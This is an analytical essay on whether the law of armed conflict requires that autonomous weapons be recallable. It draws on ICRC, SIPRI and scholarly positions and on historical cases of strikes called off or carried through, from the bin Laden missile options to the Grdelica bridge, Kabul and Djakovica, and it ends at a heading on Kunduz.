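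The ICRC argues that attackers cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying their autonomous weapon made it impossible. If another weapon would have let a person step in before the strike, the law may have required them to use that one. The ICRC also says designers should let users watch what is happening and deactivate the weapon in time to cancel an attack when the law requires it. It does not accept advance instructions or technical features such as automatic deactivation as sufficient on their own.

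But even the ICRC does not insist on the strict reading. It allows for autonomous weapons in which users cannot intervene, provided that the weapons have an effective mechanism for destroying or neutralising themselves and a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. These mechanisms limit how long the danger lasts, but they do not protect an ambulance that drives past before they take effect.

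In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) trace such disagreements to two views of the law. Some states and experts think only effects matter legally, so armies may combine people and machines however they like as long as the results are lawful. Others think the law also requires people to evaluate and judge during military operations. On the first view, a weapon that reliably spared everyone it should spare would need no recall signal. On the second, a weapon that left nobody able to reconsider a strike might be unlawful even if it made no mistakes.

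The SIPRI researchers do not choose between these views, and they find that existing law gives no general answer about how people and machines must share the work. But they conclude that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, limit them as the law requires and trace them to the people responsible. A weapon that cannot be recalled might meet these requirements during a short search for warships in an empty stretch of sea, where little could go wrong.

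### When an attack begins

The duty to cancel applies to attacks, which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. It is clear when an attack with a rifle begins, but less clear with an autonomous weapon, which may fly for hours between activation and its first strike and may strike several times.

The ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because people cannot assess the attack after that. It also treats each engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack. It supports its timing by citing a 1996 treaty on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks as soon as someone lays a mine. Critics could answer that a soldier laying a mine cannot assess the person who will step on it either, and that many states banned anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997.

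Sari rejects the ICRC's timing. He is writing about the duty to verify targets, not the duty to cancel, but both depend on knowing what a strike is about to hit and whom it will harm. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the specific object about to be hit is that target. An operator can decide before launch that enemy radars are military objectives, but she cannot confirm that a particular signal comes from an enemy radar until the weapon has detected it. She also cannot weigh the likely harm to civilians around a target whose location nobody knows.

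Sari argues that if only people may make legal assessments, and nobody can complete them until the weapon has selected a target, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. The ICRC does not claim that, so he thinks it should accept that a machine may carry out part of the assessment if it does so well enough.

One of his examples is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars. Before launch, people decide which radars count as hostile and load their signatures. The Harpy then compares the signals it picks up with those signatures and dives on a radar that matches. Its manufacturer says it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The machine confirms the target using the same hostile signal that led people to treat such radars as lawful targets. A munition that recognises vehicles from learned visual features takes over more of the verification, and those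 features are only a proxy for the facts that make a vehicle a lawful target.

Someone or something still has to judge the risk to civilians after the weapon has found its target. Attackers can send the sensor data back to people, which slows the attack. They can leave the judgement to the machine, although Sari thinks present AI is not capable of this. Or they can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful. He thinks the law requires people to be involved, other things being equal, where they could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, but not where the delay would destroy the military advantage.

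Sari is right that nobody can verify a target before finding it. The ICRC's approach works best when the search is so short and the area so empty that the commander already knows nearly everything that matters at activation. That is why the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, area and duration. Sari reports that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac leave open how long an assessment remains valid after activation and whether anyone must update it.

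### A two-hour search

Suppose a drone with four small missiles is set to search a road for enemy troop carriers from 10:00 until noon, and can fire without human approval. At 10:45 the commander's staff learn that refugees are driving along the road in similar vehicles. At 11:20 the drone selects one of the refugees' vehicles and fires a missile that takes ten seconds to arrive.

If the attack began at activation, it has been under way for 45 minutes when the report comes in, and the duty to cancel applies at once. If the commander has a link to the drone, she must use it to cancel the attack. If she has no link, lawyers would have to ask whether her assessment at 10:00 of two hours of possible strikes was reasonable. If she could have expected civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon, the ICRC would call the launch itself an indiscriminate attack. Otherwise, she may have complied with the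 law even though the refugees will die.

If the attack begins only when the drone selects a target, the commander has no attack to cancel at 10:45, and her duty to cancel lasts for the ten seconds after 11:20. She still cannot ignore the report, because Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and on Sari's account the target still has to be verified. With a working link, she must act on the report under either theory. Without one, the choice of theory affects whose conduct is examined and when. Counting from activation means judging the commander's forecast at 10:00, while counting from selection makes it more important whether the drone could tell a refugee's vehicle from a troop carrier and held its fire when the match was poor.

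A lawyer might also treat the whole two hours as one attack. Suppose the drone destroys three troop carriers on an empty stretch of road, and the fourth is beside a bus with ten civilian passengers. The commander would then weigh all four troop carriers against the ten civilian lives, whereas if each strike were a separate attack, she would weigh only the fourth carrier against them and would be much more likely to have to cancel the last strike. The ICRC would have her justify each strike separately unless the strikes were related, as when several munitions attack the radars of one air-defence system.

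### Surrender and wounds after activation

Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacking anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. This covers soldiers who clearly show that they intend to surrender and soldiers too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. The prohibition applies whichever theory of the attack is correct.

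A rifleman who sees raised hands has to hold his fire. It is less clear what someone "should recognise" if she activated a weapon two hours earlier and is now asleep. The excuse that she had no way of seeing this particular surrender looks weak. Soldiers surrender in most wars, so anyone who sends a weapon to attack them should foresee that some will, and the ICRC expects commanders to allow at activation for every reasonably foreseeable change.

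The ICRC doubts that a target profile could identify wounded soldiers who can no longer fight. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of pain or move towards enemy lines to get medical help, which a sensor might register as an advance. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations, and it wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons. It also argues that using weapons unable to recognise surrender or helplessness may amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. This risk is greatest with swarms, because an army could arguably violate the ban on denying quarter by launching one, even before any enemy soldier tried to surrender.

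Schmitt and Thurnher think the weapon should not attack if a reasonable human attacker with the same information would hold back. They add that a machine does not need to protect itself, so its designers could have it wait until someone shoots at it. This would help a soldier whose intentions are unclear. The comparison with a human attacker helps him less if the sensors miss his gesture, because a reasonable person with the same poor image might fire too.

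Limiting autonomous weapons to attacking vehicles does not remove the problem. Suppose a driver hears a munition overhead, jumps out of his army truck and stands beside it with his hands up. The truck is still a military objective, and the munition is aimed at the truck, not at him. The rule on excessive harm, as the ICRC states it, counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects, and the driver is still a soldier. Read literally, the law would forbid a rifleman to shoot him but might allow the munition to kill him along with the truck. Some lawyers avoid this result by including wounded and surrendering soldiers among the people attackers must try to spare. An operator who could see him could at least steer the munition away or wait until he had moved.

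### Discretion bound in advance

The Israeli lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti make the strongest legal case for the strict reading in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016). Under administrative law, officials who have discretion over people must actually use it. A licensing officer with a policy of rejecting late applications, for example, must still hear why an applicant was late. Lieblich and Benvenisti think that a state using force has a similar duty towards the people its decisions affect. They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful because a state that programs a weapon to select its own targets binds its discretion in advance.

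Their argument does not necessarily rule out every bomb that cannot be recalled. A pilot who releases one has usually considered the target shortly before, whereas nobody has considered the particular vehicle that a drone will find at 11:20. The licensing officer may keep his policy if he is willing to make exceptions. Similarly, a supervisor who saw each target in time to refuse the strike might satisfy the duty.

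Sari disagrees with the conclusion. He argues that the law imposes duties on those who plan or decide on attacks but does not dictate what tools they use to carry them out. In support, he cites William Boothby, who observes that the wording of Article 57(2) leaves open whether a person or a machine takes the precautions. He also cites Marco Sassòli, who accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they set the machine's parameters and make sure it has the information to apply them. Sari also points to the text that states are negotiating at the United Nations, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, an approach that would make little sense if all of them were already illegal.

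These replies are persuasive against the claim that a person must do everything. But Sari insists that the law requires attackers to verify each particular target, not just a category, so he partly agrees with Lieblich and Benvenisti. He differs from them mainly in letting a machine do the verification. If the machine does it badly, the state cannot defend itself by arguing that it thought carefully about the category.

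### Israel's ruling on targeted killings

In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the army's policy of killing suspected militants. Because Israel had not joined the Protocol, the court applied customary law. It held that the legality of each killing depended on its circumstances, and it neither approved nor banned the policy as a whole. Civilians could lose their protection from attack while they took a direct part in hostilities, but the army had to meet several conditions before killing one.

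The army needed well-founded, thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities, and the court described the army's burden of proof as heavy. The army could not kill him if a less harmful measure, such as arrest, would do. The likely harm to bystanders had to be proportionate. After the strike, an independent investigation had to examine whether the army had identified the right person and how it had conducted the attack. In suitable cases, the state should compensate innocent victims.

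None of these conditions concerns recalling a munition, and an investigation comes too late to cancel the strike. The army could verify a man's identity and then drop a bomb that nobody could redirect. But the conditions about arrest and bystanders depend on what is happening around him. If he leaves a fortified house and drives up to an army checkpoint, soldiers may be able to arrest him, in which case the army can no longer justify killing him. If his children get into the car, the harm may become disproportionate. An army that approved the strike on Monday and stopped watching would not know on Thursday whether the strike still met the conditions. The ruling therefore presupposes that someone can reconsider the decision until launch. It does not clearly require that anyone be able to do so after launch, though the customary duty to cancel would still apply if someone could.

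The ruling would be much harder to satisfy with a weapon that searched for its own targets. Sari points out that an army can meet the court's standard of verification only for a particular individual. A weapon programmed to attack armed men would attack people whose identities and activities nobody had checked. A weapon that recognised the face of one man, whom officials had investigated and approved, might meet the standard, but someone would still need to send it an update if soldiers could now arrest him.

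## Targeted operations called off or carried through before release

Israel's Supreme Court assumed that officials could reconsider a planned killing until launch. Official inquiries and interviews with participants describe some officials who did so and others who did not. In each operation below, people chose the target in advance and could still stop the attack before anyone fired.

### Missile strikes on bin Laden

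In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, US Navy ships fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan. The CIA expected the group's leader, Osama bin Laden, to be meeting his lieutenants there. The missiles killed 20 to 30 people and probably missed him by a few hours, according to *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. Over the next nine months, US officials considered three more missile strikes on him and ordered none.

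On 20 December 1998, intelligence indicated that bin Laden would spend the night at the governor's residence in Kandahar. Ships in the Arabian Sea could fire within a few hours of receiving target data, and Gary Schroen, the CIA's lead officer in the field, urged headquarters to strike that night. President Clinton's senior security advisers held an urgent teleconference. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded US forces in the region, predicted that a strike would kill or wound well over 200 bystanders and worried about a nearby mosque. An intelligence officer on the Joint Staff predicted half as many casualties and no damage to the mosque. Some participants also recalled doubts about the source, or concern that no one had seen bin Laden for hours. The advisers decided not to recommend a strike to Clinton. Later intelligence appeared to show that bin Laden had left his room before the missiles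 would have arrived.

The next chance came in February 1999 at a desert hunting camp south of Kandahar, where missiles were less likely to hit bystanders. The military began preparing on 8 February. On 9 February, intelligence confirmed the camp's location and showed an official United Arab Emirates aircraft nearby. Informants expected bin Laden to visit the Emiratis in the main camp until at least midmorning on 11 February, and the missiles were due to be ready that morning. No order came, and by 12 February he had apparently moved on. CIA and defence officials told the 9/11 Commission that policymakers had feared killing an Emirati prince. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, said the strike was called off after consultations with CIA director George Tenet because the intelligence was dubious, although Schroen thought it was very reliable.

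The best opportunity to kill bin Laden was probably in May 1999, when CIA informants tracked him in and around Kandahar for five days and nights. The head of the agency's bin Laden unit counted three chances in 36 hours. A senior military officer expected the missiles to be launched and knew of nobody at the Pentagon or the CIA who thought the strike was a bad gamble, but the order came to stand down.

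The Commission heard several explanations. CIA managers told their staff that the military doubted the intelligence and worried about bystanders. The officer had heard that Tenet gave the intelligence a 50-50 chance of being right. Tenet remembered that it came from a single uncorroborated source, but he apparently missed the decisive meeting, and the deputy who stood in for him recalled presenting the intelligence favourably. Faulty intelligence had also just led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which may have made everyone more cautious. Policymakers did not actively consider another missile strike on bin Laden before September 2001.

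### The plane from Athens

On 23 October 1982, two Israeli fighters intercepted a transport plane over the Mediterranean, and the lead pilot asked for permission to engage. Israel's defence minister, Ariel Sharon, wanted to kill Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, believed Arafat was on board. The journalist Ronen Bergman reconstructed the next hour from interviews with the officers involved.

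The Mossad's evidence looked strong. Two informants inside the PLO had said Arafat would fly from Athens to Cairo. Two agents at the airport reported they had seen him and gave the plane's registration number. When headquarters asked them to check, they said he had grown a longer beard as a disguise. The plane took off at 4:30 p.m., and the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, ordered the air force commander, David Ivry, to shoot it down.

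Ivry did not see why Arafat would go to Cairo, or why a man of his standing would travel in a cargo plane. He kept asking for more confirmation while Eitan kept telephoning to ask whether the plane had been shot down. When the pilots asked to fire, Ivry refused. At 4:55 the Mossad called to say other sources placed Arafat nowhere near Greece. At 5:23 a further report identified the passenger as Arafat's younger brother Fathi, a pediatrician who was taking 30 wounded Palestinian children to Egypt for treatment. Ivry ordered the fighters home.

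Before take-off he had also told the lead pilot not to fire without hearing his order, even if the radio failed, because he knew that an eager pilot might mistake a burst of static for permission.

Sharon kept trying, and between November 1982 and early January 1983 fighters took off at least five more times to intercept aircraft believed to be carrying Arafat. Sharon's adjutant says that these were all private planes, but at least three officers told Bergman that some were commercial airliners. Air force commanders thought the orders were manifestly illegal and obstructed them. Once they set the radios in the airborne command post to the wrong frequencies, and another time they told Eitan that they had identified the target too late. At other times they stalled until the plane had left the area where they could shoot it down undetected.

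### Iran, June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US surveillance drone, and the US military prepared to strike three Iranian sites that night. President Trump wrote on Twitter the next morning that he had asked how many people would die and a general had told him 150. He said he stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due because he considered that toll out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

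It is unclear how close the strike came to happening. The New York Times cited an official who said planes were already in the air. Trump told NBC News that none had taken off and that he had never given final approval. By his account, he withheld an order that everyone expected him to give.

It is also unclear what changed. Military staffs normally estimate casualties while planning a strike, so the figure of 150 may have been new only to the president. He was also not applying the rule on excessive civilian harm, since he weighed Iranian deaths, without distinguishing soldiers from civilians, against the American loss that had provoked the strike. A commander could consider a strike lawful under that rule and still object to it for the same reason he did.

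### The bombing of Salah Shehadeh

Salah Shehadeh headed the operational branch of Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement, in Gaza. Brookings' *Targeted Killing American Style* attributes to him up to 52 attacks that killed 236 people. Israeli officials considered other ways to stop him, but he kept changing houses, and a ground operation in a crowded district seemed too dangerous to Israeli troops and civilians. They decided to bomb a house where he was staying.

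Israel twice aborted the operation against Salah Shehadeh because his daughter was in the house when the strike was due, according to *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*, the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of the inquiry that reported in 2011. At the time, J. Weekly quoted Shimon Peres, then foreign minister, as saying that Israel had postponed the attack eight times because of the danger to civilians. Brookings also gives eight but attributes all of them to the daughter's presence. Peres may have been counting plans that officials dropped at an earlier stage.

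On 22 July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the house. It killed Shehadeh, another Hamas member, Shehadeh's wife and his 15-year-old daughter Iman. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 13 uninvolved civilians killed, most of whom were in a garage and huts next to the house. Al Mezan (2011), a Palestinian human rights group, counts 13 dead besides Shehadeh, eight of them children, and 150 injured.

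Several people in the chain of command could have stopped the strike. The deputy heads of the army and of the Israel Security Agency (Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence service) were among those who voiced objections or reservations but then accepted their superiors' decision. The commission found that the decision-makers had incomplete and inconsistent information about who was in the neighbouring buildings and didn't appreciate how uncertain it was. The agency had spent a long time studying Shehadeh but only a few days on the area around the house.

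The commission also explained why officials had given too little weight to the neighbours. They had put enormous resources into finding Shehadeh, they feared losing track of him, and they did not expect conditions for a strike to be as good again. The earlier cancellations may have added to this pressure, though the commission does not make that connection. Most of the senior officials involved said they would not have gone ahead if they had foreseen the harm.

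The commission judged the harm disproportionate in hindsight but found no crime and recommended no disciplinary action. It wanted intelligence staff to point out gaps in their information, and it wanted the politicians who approve a strike to hear senior officials' serious reservations. Friedman reported in *'Deaths in 2002 Shehadeh killing came from faulty intel'* that Yesh Gvul, the Israeli group whose court petition had led to the inquiry, called the commission's report a whitewash.

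### A smaller bomb for Hamas's leaders

Fear of another such bombing influenced the next major decision. On 6 September 2003 Israeli intelligence reported that eight Hamas leaders were meeting in a house in a crowded part of Gaza. Avi Dichter, the head of the Israel Security Agency, wanted an all-out attack. General Moshe Yaalon, the army's chief of staff, worried about civilian deaths, and they argued for much of the day.

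Officials compromised on the bomb. Israel National News reported that Sharon, by then prime minister, and his defence minister approved the mission with a 250-kilogram laser-guided bomb instead of a one-ton bomb. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Security and Defense Still No Strategy*, the strike targeted only the top floor, where intelligence officials believed the leaders were meeting.

The leaders were on the ground floor. The bomb destroyed the third floor, and the host's wife and four children, who were on the second, survived. Hamas's founder, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, hurt his hand, and the blast lightly wounded another Hamas member and 12 neighbours, according to The New York Sun's *Israel Faces 'Tragic Dilemma' Over Targeted Killing*. Yaalon said years later that he still did not know whether he had been right.

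Four days after the failed strike, and a day after two Palestinian suicide bombers attacked, Israel dropped a half-ton bomb on the home of Mahmud Zahar, a Hamas spokesman. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, September 10, 2003* records that the bomb wounded him, killed his son, a bodyguard and a third Palestinian, and injured 26 people, including his wife and daughter. A helicopter strike killed Yassin the following March.

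### The raid on bin Laden's house

In late 1999 the CIA estimated that US special forces would have a 95 per cent chance of capturing bin Laden if they were sent to Afghanistan, but that the chance of their being sent was under 5 per cent. In May 2011 President Obama sent special forces after him to a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. One of the two helicopters carrying the assault team lost lift and came down inside the compound.

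After a helicopter crashed during the raid to capture or kill bin Laden, Obama or the mission's commander could have ordered the team to withdraw. The team had lost an aircraft and probably the advantage of surprise, which made the raid more dangerous for the Americans but did not weaken the case for capturing or killing him. The team went ahead, killed bin Laden and four other people, blew up the damaged helicopter and left with the help of a reserve aircraft.

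Soldiers on a raid decide at each door whether to fire, rather than once at release, and they are close enough to see a surrender or a child. A missile that hit the house would have given the people inside no chance to be spared in this way, but a raid puts the soldiers at risk of being killed.

### Reversals and orders never given

A strike being "called off" can mean that someone recalled the aircraft or that officials decided not to launch it. Only a recall shows that a person can take back a decision to kill. The table covers the strikes that did not go ahead.

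| Operation | Main reasons | Had anyone ordered the strike? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kandahar, December 1998 | Forecast of harm to bystanders; doubtful intelligence | No |
| Desert camp, February 1999 | Emirati officials possibly present; doubtful intelligence | No, though the military was preparing |
| Kandahar, May 1999 | Doubtful intelligence; risk to bystanders | No |
| Plane from Athens, 1982 | Doubts about the passenger, later confirmed | Yes, the chief of staff |
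| Later interceptions, 1982–83 | Officers thought the orders illegal; doubts about who was on board | Yes, though commanders obstructed them |
| Shehadeh, two earlier attempts | His daughter was in the house | Apparently, since the operation was under way |
| Iran, June 2019 | President judged the deaths out of proportion | Accounts differ |

The American record on bin Laden contains no clear reversal of a missile strike. The closest case came before the August 1998 launch, when Clinton removed a tannery in Sudan from the target list because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people there without doing bin Laden much harm. The two attempts to kill Shehadeh that were called off because of his daughter count as reversals.

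The 1982 interception was an unusual reversal because Sharon and Eitan, who had decided to kill Arafat, did not change their minds. Ivry, who was between them and the pilots in the chain of command, stopped the attack by refusing to pass on the order. An interceptor programmed to destroy the plane with that registration number would have found it and fired.

Most of these operations needed approval to go ahead, so doubt was enough to stop them. In bin Laden's case, it was enough that advisers were not persuaded he was there, even without proof that he was elsewhere. If the strikes had gone ahead unless vetoed, a commander whose doubts grew during the flight, as Ivry's did, would have had to get a message through in time to stop the attack.

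New or disputed facts explain nearly all the decisions to stop. No target surrendered or lost his status as a lawful target, which is unsurprising when targets don't know an attack is coming. Trump's decision comes closest to a change of heart, although he too had just heard a casualty estimate. The records include no case of someone sparing a lawful target out of pity. The moral argument for leaving room for mercy therefore gets little support from planned killings, where the people deciding seldom see the target and have usually spent months trying to find him.

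### Could a preset rule have stopped the same strikes?

Commanders could easily have written some of these decisions as rules in advance. A rule against bombing the house while Shehadeh's daughter was inside would have stopped the two earlier attempts, provided that a person or machine could recognise her. Ivry's instruction to treat silence as a no was already such a rule, and a machine could follow it more reliably than a pilot eager to fire.

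Ynetnews' *Israel's cat-and-mouse game with Yasser Arafat* describes another occasion, when five snipers had Arafat in their sights but could not fire because Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, had made a promise to President Reagan. Begin had ruled out the shot beforehand, so no one at the scene had to decide to spare him.

Numerical limits are harder to rely on. If the United States had programmed a limit of 150 bystanders killed or wounded into its strike system in December 1998, Zinni's forecast would have stopped the attack, while the Joint Staff officer's would probably have allowed it. The result would have depended on which estimate someone entered. Israel also tried to settle such questions in advance. After an operation in 2002 killed 15 Palestinian civilians, General Amos Yadlin, later head of military intelligence, began work on ethical guidelines with a philosopher and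 asked a mathematician for a formula for acceptable civilian casualties. Yaalon and Dichter still disagreed in September 2003, and The New York Sun reported that they were continuing the argument years later.

The plane from Athens shows how a sensible rule could have failed. An instruction to fire only if two informants agreed, two agents recognised the passenger and the tail number matched would have allowed the strike, because the plane met all three conditions. Ivry was suspicious because the story did not fit what he knew of Arafat's politics and dignity. A designer who had thought of this could have included it, but a story can be implausible for many reasons.

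What happened to Shehadeh's neighbours depended mainly on what the planners assumed about a building when nobody knew who was inside. They mistakenly assumed that an unobserved hut was empty, and a weapon programmed with the same assumption would have repeated their mistake faster. If the weapon had instead been programmed to assume the hut was occupied, it would not have dropped the bomb, but it might also not have carried out most other strikes in Gaza.

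Rules can also stop operations that should continue. An instruction to abandon the Abbottabad raid if a helicopter was lost would have seemed prudent, but the team would have flown home without bin Laden. In the Iranian case, a limit on deaths would have worked if someone had asked the president to set one that morning. He apparently considered how many deaths were too many only when the strike was about to begin, and some people may need a deadline before they consider that question.

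### The trouble with the record

We can't infer from these cases how often officials stop a strike when they have reason to, because governments seldom publish operations that they cancelled. Bergman first heard about the plane from Athens in 2011, and one of the people he approached said he had been waiting more than 30 years for someone to ask. If Ivry had called off other flights, we might not know. General Dan Halutz, who commanded the Israeli air force from 2000 to 2004, told reporters that he had supervised 80 to 100 targeted killings with a 90 per cent success rate. We would also need the number that never went ahead to calculate how often people stopped.

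Most of these stories also come from the participants themselves. Uzi Dayan, who led the team hunting Arafat in Beirut in 1982, said that Arafat owed his survival to luck "and me". He said that whenever he expected a bombing to kill many civilians, he reported that the targets were not ready. His account may well be true, but people like to remember the times they held back. Ynetnews' *New book* gives the same times and quotations for the Athens episode as Bergman does, but it summarises his book and so is not independent confirmation.

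The inquiries came years after the operations they examined. The Commission questioned American officials after bin Laden had attacked New York and Washington. The attacks made those who had wanted to strike him earlier look prescient and left those who had hesitated with much to explain, which may account for some of the conflicting memories of May 1999. The Shehadeh commission began work more than five years after the bombing, and representatives of the victims refused to appear before it.

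Planned killings also allow much more time than ordinary combat. Ivry had 53 minutes between Eitan's order and the report that identified the passenger, and he had a staff to make inquiries. The American officials had hours in December 1998 and days the following May. A tank gunner who sees a vehicle come round a corner may have a few seconds and no one to consult. Cases in which generals stopped an attack with time and staff available are weak evidence that the gunner could stop one without them.

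### What stopping cost

The strongest practical argument for a cancellable strike is that an army can usually try again. Israel could do so because it watched Gaza closely and could reach any house there within minutes. It had killed most of Hamas's leaders in the territory within a year of the failed strike on their meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Strikes at Hamas Training Field, Killing 14*. Dichter could reply that surviving leaders had months to organise attacks. The suicide bombings three days after the meeting do not prove his point, since the bombers might have struck even if every leader in the house had died.

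Officials sometimes held back to protect bystanders, only for a later strike to kill bystanders anyway. They twice held back to spare Shehadeh's daughter, then killed her on the third attempt. The small bomb spared the family on the second floor, but the bomb dropped on Zahar's house four days later killed his son. Any count of the lives saved by cancelling a strike must subtract the deaths in the strike that replaced it.

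The United States had fewer chances to capture or kill bin Laden. In May 1998, before the embassy bombings, Tenet cancelled a CIA plan for Afghan tribesmen to seize him from his compound. The CIA had rehearsed the plan repeatedly and put its chance of success at 30 to 40 per cent. No later plan to capture him before September 2001 was as well prepared, and his security became harder to penetrate. The missile strike of May 1999 did not go ahead either, and the opportunity did not return before al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Nobody can say whether the missiles would have hit bin Laden, or whether his death would have prevented those attacks.

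The strike on bin Laden that was called off in December 1998 would probably have missed him, since later intelligence suggests he had left his room in time, and it might have killed a hundred people or more. The Joint Staff's deputy director for operations knew about that intelligence when he spoke to the 9/11 Commission, but he still thought the strike should have gone ahead.

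## Attacks already under way

Once a weapon is in flight or a gun is firing, the people in charge have far less time to stop the attack than the officials who hunted bin Laden and Arafat had. Inquiries into several attacks have established what the people in charge saw, when they saw it and how long they took to act.

### A train on the Grdelica bridge

In April 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A crew member many miles from the bridge guided the bomb by watching a screen about five inches across. While the bomb was in flight, a passenger train ran onto the bridge, and the explosion cut one of its five coaches in half. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. The attack killed at least 10 people and injured at least 15.

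A committee reviewed the incident for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. It had two accounts of how much warning the crew member got. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said the man saw a flash of movement with less than a second to go and could no longer "dump" the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who submitted a technical study of NATO's cockpit video, argued that events unfolded more slowly than the video suggested. The committee thought that even on Wenz's estimate, the crew member probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

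That is enough to apply the timing formula. The committee gives no flight time, but one can count back from impact instead. Between the train's appearance on the screen and the impact, the crew member had to notice the train, decide, send the command and turn the bomb. Suppose that commands reached the bomb instantly and that he needed two seconds to notice the train and two to decide. With eight seconds' warning, he would have had four left to turn the bomb. Moving it 100 metres sideways in that time takes a steady acceleration of 2 × 100 ÷ 4² = 12.5 metres per second squared, about 1.3 times gravity. If he had needed six seconds to notice and decide, the same shift in the remaining two would have taken about five times gravity. Nobody could have saved the train on Clark's figures, but a very quick crew member might have on Wenz's, depending on how hard the bomb could turn. The committee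 did not estimate that.

The committee saw other reasons why the airman might have been slow. He was in a fast aircraft in combat, probably doing several things at once, and Clark stressed how intently the airman was staring at the point he wanted to hit. Wenz believed the airman had aimed at the train deliberately. The committee answered that the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout and that the train came into view only after release. It considered the bridge a legitimate target and found too little evidence to justify a criminal investigation of the first bomb.

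The second bomb is harder to excuse. According to Clark, the crew member knew he had hit the train and circled back because he believed he still had to destroy the bridge. Smoke and cloud hid the other end, and the first explosion had pushed the train towards it, so he recognised the train there only at the last instant. But he didn't need fast reactions to avoid hitting it again, because he could have kept the second bomb on the aircraft, and the bridge would still have been there the next day. Wenz estimated that the bridge was 50 metres long, so no aiming point on it was far from the train.

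Committee members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. That settled whether to pursue anyone for a crime, but not whether NATO had met its duty to cancel the attack. Amnesty International, in a text reproduced in the ICRC's casebook, concluded that the second attack appeared to have violated that duty, unless NATO had good reason to think that destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the harm.

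### A child on the Kabul video

On 29 August 2021 a US Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul that officials believed was carrying explosives, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023). The strike killed ten civilians. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed it and found that the operators had missed at least one child who appeared in the drone's video about two minutes before launch, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

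On any plausible figures, two minutes is plenty of time to cancel the strike. The missile was still on the drone, so the crew could stop the strike by holding fire. The NZ Herald observed that if the planners had known about a child, they would most likely at least have considered assessing the target more thoroughly. After launch, a crew still guiding the missile with a laser could have tried to move it off the car, but nobody in the strike cell had seen a reason to.

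Said did not think the child was easy to see, telling reporters that "you have to be looking for it". His reviewers had plenty of time and knew that children had died when they found the evidence. Yet the operators had watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes. ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians* reports that during that time the driver got out, one child was parking the car, and other children were in the car and the courtyard.

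The operators were looking for a bomb. Officials had followed the car partly because they thought it had visited a place linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and they had noticed a computer bag like the one used in a deadly attack at the airport days earlier. KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reported that Said blamed confirmation bias, along with errors in execution and breakdowns in communication. If the car had held a bomb about to kill people at the airport, the law might have allowed the strike despite the child, so the child mattered more as a reason to doubt what the operators believed about the car.

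### Doubts about the Djakovica convoy

On 14 April 1999, NATO pilots attacked what they took for a Serb military convoy on a road near Djakovica, Kosovo. They were flying at 15,000 feet or higher, out of reach of air defences. NATO later acknowledged that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video, but said they appeared to be military to the naked eye. Refugees were travelling on the road, and the attacks killed about 70 to 75 people and injured about 100.

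The committee that examined the Grdelica bombing also reconstructed this attack. An F-16 dropped the first bomb at about 11:10, after its pilot saw dark green vehicles near a burning house. Other aircraft dropped bombs at 11:48 and 12:19. At about 12:40 someone questioned the target, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. Around 13:00 an order went out to suspend the attacks until someone could verify the target.

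The committee said in the commanders' favour that the attack stopped as soon as anyone suspected that civilians were present. That is generous, because twenty minutes passed between the doubt and the order to stop. The first F-16 dropped three more bombs between 12:35 and 12:45, and at least one of them may have fallen after somebody raised the doubt. But the committee lists no bombs after 12:45, so the pilots may have held back while people checked. Observers at the scene thought the convoy contained both military and civilian vehicles.

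One source told the prosecutor's office that a British Harrier pilot had warned an F-16 pilot that the convoy contained only tractors and civilians, and that the F-16 pilot was still ordered to fire. If so, the attackers had a reason to stop and ignored it. The committee found no other source to confirm this.

Whoever suspended the attack did so before anyone had established that the vehicles were civilian. Doubt was enough to suspend it, presumably because the aircraft could return if the convoy turned out to be military.

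### Why the firing at Kunduz continued

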